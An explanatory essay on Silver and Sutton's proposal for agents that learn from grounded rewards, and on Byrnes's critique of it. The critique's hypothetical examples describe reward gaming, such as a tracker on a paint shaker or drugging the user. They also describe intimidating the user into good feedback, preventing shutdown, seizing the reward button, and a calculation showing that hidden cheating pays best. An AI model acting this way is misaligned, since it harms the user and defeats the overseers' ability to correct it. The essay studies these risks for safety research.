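At present, experts often rate a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement. An agent that learns from such ratings can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. Suppose an agent suggests putting black pepper in a strawberry cake. A baker reading the recipe may mark it down, while someone who eats the cake may say it is delicious. Both judgements are human, but only the eater's is grounded, because it measures an effect of the recipe.

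People remain part of the agent's world. Silver and Sutton compare the agent to a dog, which learns entirely from experience, but whose experience includes people.

Grounding corrects some human mistakes better than others. Silver and Sutton write that an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have attributed physical events to spirits, and could have corrected this error only by testing its ideas against the world. No similar test could show that a patient is wrong to prefer a good dinner to a lower pulse, because most of the evidence on such questions is what the patient thinks.

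### Two levels of learning

The world has many measurable signals, including heart rates, exam results, profits, "likes" and energy use. No single signal suits every user, so Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network should select and combine them. The network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs one number, the reward. If the user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, the reward might be the result of a Spanish exam.

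Users can also report how satisfied they are, and their reports adjust the reward network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. They give no formula, but a simple version would be:

Lower level: find the policy that maximises R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Upper level: find the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that make the user most satisfied with that policy

Suppose a user called Nadia wants to get fitter. Here x₁ is the number of steps she takes each day, in thousands, x₂ is her hours of sleep, and x₃ is the fall in her resting heart rate, in beats per minute. All the weights start at 1, and the agent compares two plans:

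| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Hours of sleep | Fall in heart rate | Reward at first | Reward if sleep has a weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night runs | 14 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 40 |
| Lunchtime walks | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 44 |

The agent recommends the runs. Nadia gets fitter but complains that she is exhausted. The network raises the weight on sleep to 4, and the agent switches to the walks. That one complaint redirects an agent that learns from a constant stream of readings, which is what Silver and Sutton mean when they say that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of autonomous learning. The system still gets all its knowledge of Nadia's priorities from her.

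Silver and Sutton think such agents could be safer in some respects than a system that never changes. An agent could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and stop. Users could correct a bad reward function step by step, for example before an agent told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which might slow AI's self-improvement. But they acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene in agents that act alone for long periods, that such agents might be harder to interpret, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

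### Gaming the fitness reward

Byrnes first considers how the agent could exploit the reward signals. If "steps" means steps registered on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach Nadia's tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker registers 100,000 steps while she sleeps for eight hours, the reward is 100 + 4 × 8 = 132, three times what the walks earn. The agent could also drug her to make her sleep longer. If only her own steps counted, it could threaten to kill her unless she kept exercising, and prevent her from turning the agent off.

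The Spanish exam causes a similar problem if the agent has years to prepare. The agent could use money to hire tutors, pay for research into language teaching, or bribe the examiner. Byrnes argues that it could therefore get a higher reward by making copies of itself that earn or steal as much money as possible.

An agent would need to be very capable to do most of this. The examples concern what the reward function favours, and a better planner will come closer to achieving it.

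Adjusting the weights doesn't obviously help. When Nadia finds her tracker on the paint shaker and complains, the network can reduce the weight on steps to 0. Her walks then earn 4 × 8 + 2 = 34, while sixteen hours of drugged sleep earn at least 64. If the network stops rewarding sleep too, the agent can look for a drug that slows her heart. Byrnes imagines a network that can weight 100 signals. He calls the possibilities "a 100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks all of these reward functions would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously.

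His examples don't quite prove this. A neural network can do more than set weights, and it might learn to give no reward for steps that come from a paint shaker. But it would have to learn this from Nadia's complaints, so the safety of the scheme would depend on her feedback.

### Feedback as another target

Silver discussed the paperclip problem on DeepMind's podcast, in a passage that Byrnes quotes. He imagined a system that had human wellbeing as its overall goal and understood people's signs of happiness and distress. Once its paperclip-making began to distress people, it would change its mixture of rewards. Silver added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

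Byrnes replies that an agent can also manipulate signs of distress. If Nadia's satisfaction is part of the reward, the agent can raise the reward by making her healthier, frightening her into giving good reports, or altering her so that she shows less distress. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton allow that one could view the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward, with the measured signals only helping the agent earn it. The agent would then be in the same position as the one that got its reward from a camera pointed at a box, with Nadia in place of the box.

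Keeping the two levels separate might reduce the agent's incentive to influence the user's feedback. An agent that maximises only steps, sleep and heart rate, as currently weighted, gains nothing directly when the user reports being satisfied. But a complaint changes the weights, so an agent that plans ahead has a reason to prevent complaints.

### Correcting a planner after the fact

Developers already correct bad rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, turn it off if they don't like the result, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will eventually fail because a sufficiently good planner will anticipate being corrected and plan around it, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

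Suppose Nadia's agent has 100 days left and judges its plans by the current weights. Walking honestly would earn 100 × 44 = 4,400. If it openly uses the paint shaker, she stops it after a day, and the total is 132 + 99 × 44 = 4,488. But if it walks honestly for ten days while making sure she can't find the shaker or change the weights, then uses the shaker for the remaining 90, it earns 10 × 44 + 90 × 132 = 12,320. Because Nadia would stop open cheating, it earns barely more than honest walking, and hidden cheating is by far the best plan.

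The loop works on weak agents because they can't hide the shaker. Byrnes worries that developers may not notice when an agent becomes able to hide it, since concealment is part of the agent's plan. There might be warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but he expects developers to train those away and believe they have solved the problem.

Even an unintentional mistake can be impossible to correct. When an agent tries a plan it has overrated, the lower-than-expected reward usually reduces its estimate for next time. But if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function, that correction comes too late.

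Making the agent care only about the next hour's reward, as Cohen suggested, would remove most of its reason for a ten-day deception. Other researchers at DeepMind have studied MONA, a technique meant to stop agents from carrying out long-term strategies that people don't understand. But Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals for months or years and find strategies that wouldn't occur to a human. Byrnes reluctantly agrees that general AI will probably need long-term goals.

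### Watching Ahmed in a queue

Living among people for years might still change what an agent wants, as it seems to change what children want. Byrnes answers with an example in which someone watches Ahmed stand in a queue and learns that he wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds him standing there. The watcher now knows one way to get ice cream, but has a reason to join the queue only if they already want some.

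Understanding Ahmed better wouldn't change this. Byrnes points out that hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking, and then kill them.

Most people respond to the queue differently, because they want to fit in and follow norms for their own sake. Seeing Ahmed queue makes them slightly more inclined to do the same, especially if they admire him. In another of Byrnes's examples, people are more likely to start skateboarding if somebody they admire does it, and less likely if somebody they despise does. They respond in opposite ways to seeing the same thing, so the motive can't come from the observation alone.

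An agent without this motive would queue only as long as pushing in was worse for it than waiting, like the agents that learned to obey rules under threat of punishment. Byrnes says people often assume that an agent that cooperates in the 95 per cent of situations where cooperating benefits it will also cooperate in the other 5 per cent. He thinks they assume this because most humans would.

He argues that today's language models are also a misleading guide, because pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that learns to predict what polite people write will write politely without being rewarded for it. An agent that learns from experience can predict every step Ahmed takes without taking those steps itself. It will imitate him only if its past rewards have led it to want to, as happened with the DeepMind agent that followed its companion between coloured spheres.

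Byrnes concludes that powerful agents of this kind are indifferent to people by default, however well they understand them. If one seems kind, people should assume it is pretending, unless its reward function makes kindness attractive in itself.

The queue example is logically convincing, but the prediction about trained agents depends on a further premise. If Turner is right about training, an agent rewarded for improving Nadia's health might come to care about her. Byrnes answers that the agents in this plan never stop learning, so each time caring about her lowered the agent's reward, it would care a little less.

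### What a social drive might be

Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, since some people are both very capable and kind, but he can't yet say exactly what the brain rewards.

In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes describes one likely component, a "drive to feel liked / admired". He imagines two eight-year-olds at break time. Joey has just read a book about trains and Billy one about dinosaurs, and each keeps changing the subject to his own book because he enjoys seeing the other's excited face. A commenter asked why people with such a drive don't form groups and admire each other all day. Byrnes answered that admiration is most rewarding when it comes from somebody the admired person sees as important, and that people start to take an unconditional admirer for granted and then try to impress somebody else.

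Copying only this drive into a machine would be questionable, since an agent could also win admiration by flattery or fraud. Byrnes says many people wouldn't enjoy admiration won under false pretences. If so, the brain's reward must depend on what a person believes about the admiration as well as on seeing admiring faces.

He calls a reward "non-behaviourist" if it depends on what the learner is thinking, and not only on what it does and what happens in the world. In one commenter's example, button A makes a rabbit disappear, and button B makes it disappear painfully. After pressing either button, a person takes a pill that makes them forget. They will feel the same afterwards either way, yet most people would surely press A. As with the distant planet of happy aliens, the mere thought of the suffering puts them off pressing B.

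A very simple version for an AI would score each plan as

expected outside reward − k × the suffering the agent pictures when it considers the plan

If both buttons bring the same outside reward, any k above 0 makes the agent choose A. If B brings 3 points more and the agent pictures 2 units of suffering, k has to be greater than 1.5. To use even this formula, designers would have to recognise the thought of suffering inside a neural network and decide whose suffering counts.

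The agent could also improve its score by not thinking about the rabbit. Another commenter worried that an AI might learn to think in ways that don't trigger the penalty. Byrnes agrees that this needs attention and compares it to compassion fatigue, in which people shut others out because feeling for them is too hard. He believes the brain has ways to limit such avoidance, so he doesn't think the problem is hopeless. An AI might have an advantage over people, because its programmers could turn down its appetite for status.

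In December 2025, Byrnes published a post called *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. In February 2026 he published another, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), so he had evidently not found a reward function that changed his forecast.

### Replies and open premises

Sutton doubts that people should worry about this yet. In a talk Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether the threat was a property of AIs, which "don't even exist yet", or something people were projecting onto them. Byrnes points out that in other work, including the chapter with Silver, Sutton does reason about agents that don't exist yet.

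One commenter argued that companies will have to solve reward hacking before they can build very capable agents. AlphaZero trained in games that gave it almost no way to cheat, but an agent that does research can earn its reward by writing papers that look good and are wrong, and then stop improving. Byrnes answered that an owner could tell an agent to make a billion dollars, then press a reward button only when the money was in the bank and had passed careful checks. The agent could be very useful without caring about anyone, until it was able to seize the button. The commenter replied that an agent that could earn a billion dollars could probably seize the button already, so a year of good behaviour would be encouraging. Byrnes agreed, provided that the agent really could have seized the button and chose not to.

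This exchange does not settle whether an agent becomes profitable before it becomes dangerous, or how long before. A long interval would give researchers time to study capable agents, but also give companies a reason to keep building them.

Another commenter found the examples of coercion unrealistic because an agent whose values are still forming is too weak to force anybody to give good feedback, and each attempt would bring it bad feedback. This commenter expected the agent instead to learn some strange proxy for reward that makes it behave badly in new situations. Byrnes compared the argument to saying that a chess program that learns early not to lose its queen will never discover a queen sacrifice. His point was that a learner that keeps exploring will get past its early lessons.

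The chess comparison doesn't hold in every case, because early values sometimes prevail, as when Byrnes avoids cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted. An agent that already cared about Nadia might avoid the paint shaker for a similar reason. A chess program has no such reason to avoid sacrificing a queen. So how long an agent's early values last may depend on whether it can foresee that an action would change them. Nobody has tested this in the kind of agent Silver and Sutton describe.

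A third commenter suggested that somebody sympathetic to Silver might say the sketch is incomplete but researchers can improve it before agents become capable of irreversible harm. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution until somebody finds one.

Others would rather contain misaligned agents than wait for a way to align them. Developers could restrict what the agents can do, use them for alignment research, and reset their memories so that they never learn how to defeat the restrictions. Byrnes considers it a bad plan to depend on outwitting hostile agents that keep getting more capable. Resetting memories also fits poorly with Silver and Sutton's proposal, because it deprives agents of the lifelong experience they are supposed to learn from.

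Much of the dispute rests on conjecture. Byrnes assumes that nearly all of a future agent's behaviour will come from reinforcement learning, but an agent that started as a language model might keep some habits from human text. AlphaProof, the chapter's own example, started from human proofs. Byrnes bases his claim that no known reward function is safe on particular examples and on an offer to find the flaw in any reward function anyone writes down. This is a fair challenge but not a proof. The best experimental evidence that indifference is the default comes from much simpler agents, such as those of Hughes and colleagues, which had no reason to share apples until the designers added a term for guilt.

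### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported in January that Silver had left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. In April the company raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. Sovereign AI, a British government fund, is one of the investors. Google Cloud provides the company's computing infrastructure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. In September Kahn reported that four former DeepMind colleagues had joined Silver. Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that could beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II.

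The company's goal is stricter than the plan in the 2025 chapter. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin of Sequoia, an investor in the company, describes a "superlearner" that has no pretraining and discovers all its knowledge through its own experience. Index Ventures, another investor, adds in *The Superlearner* that the system should eventually rediscover and surpass humanity's greatest inventions, including language.

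Players in signalling games invent simple languages, so the idea isn't absurd. But a superlearner would have to learn English and other human conventions from people afterwards, and much faster than DORA learned Diplomacy. Byrnes trusts the apparent kindness of today's language models mainly because they take most of their behaviour from people, and training without human text would also remove that reason.

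Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, shares its name with OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), an agent design he presented in 2025. The agent would set itself small problems, learn skills for solving them, learn to predict what those skills achieve, and plan with these predictions. Every part of it would keep learning for as long as it ran. OaK describes how an agent could acquire knowledge and abilities, but leaves the choice of reward to somebody else. Sutton recently said that prior knowledge does no harm as long as the agent keeps learning, which suggests that he is less strict than Ineffable about starting from nothing.

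It is too early to judge either company by results. Ineffable's investors describe the superlearner as something still to be built, and Oak Lab is even younger.

### What simulations could show

Silver told WIRED in April 2026 that simulations will show how agents treat lesser intelligences. Simulations could certainly reveal some failures. If an agent in a simulated world starved or enslaved weaker creatures whenever it benefited, that would be strong evidence against releasing it.

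Researchers could also use simulations to compare reward functions. They might give a powerful agent the chance to take food from a weaker creature that can't retaliate and will never be useful to it. They would test agents with and without a proposed social drive, and let them keep learning to see whether any restraint lasted. If only the agents with the drive left the food alone, this would support Byrnes's view that the drive has to be built in, but restraint in agents without it would count against his view.

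A superlearner might be a better subject for such tests than a language model, which has read about AI evaluations and may suspect that it is being tested. An agent that has never seen human text might not know that anything exists outside its simulation, and so might have no reason to change its behavior for outside observers.

Good behaviour would be harder to interpret. If researchers see no mistreatment in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only for situations like those they tested. The opportunities that matter most, such as a chance for an agent to take permanent control of its own reward, may be rare or hard to simulate. Silver and Sutton say that earlier reinforcement learning agents failed to progress from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended real-world problems.

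Repeated testing can also make the test unreliable. If developers change the reward every time an agent mistreats the simulated creatures, they will end up with an agent that passes, whether or not it cares about weaker creatures. To find out whether it does, they would need to test it in new situations that played no part in training.

People would also differ from the creatures in most such simulations, because they would be less intelligent than the agent but still able to switch it off. An agent might leave a weaker creature alone because the creature never gets in its way. A relevant simulation would therefore have to give the weaker creatures an off switch and give the agent a way to take it from them.
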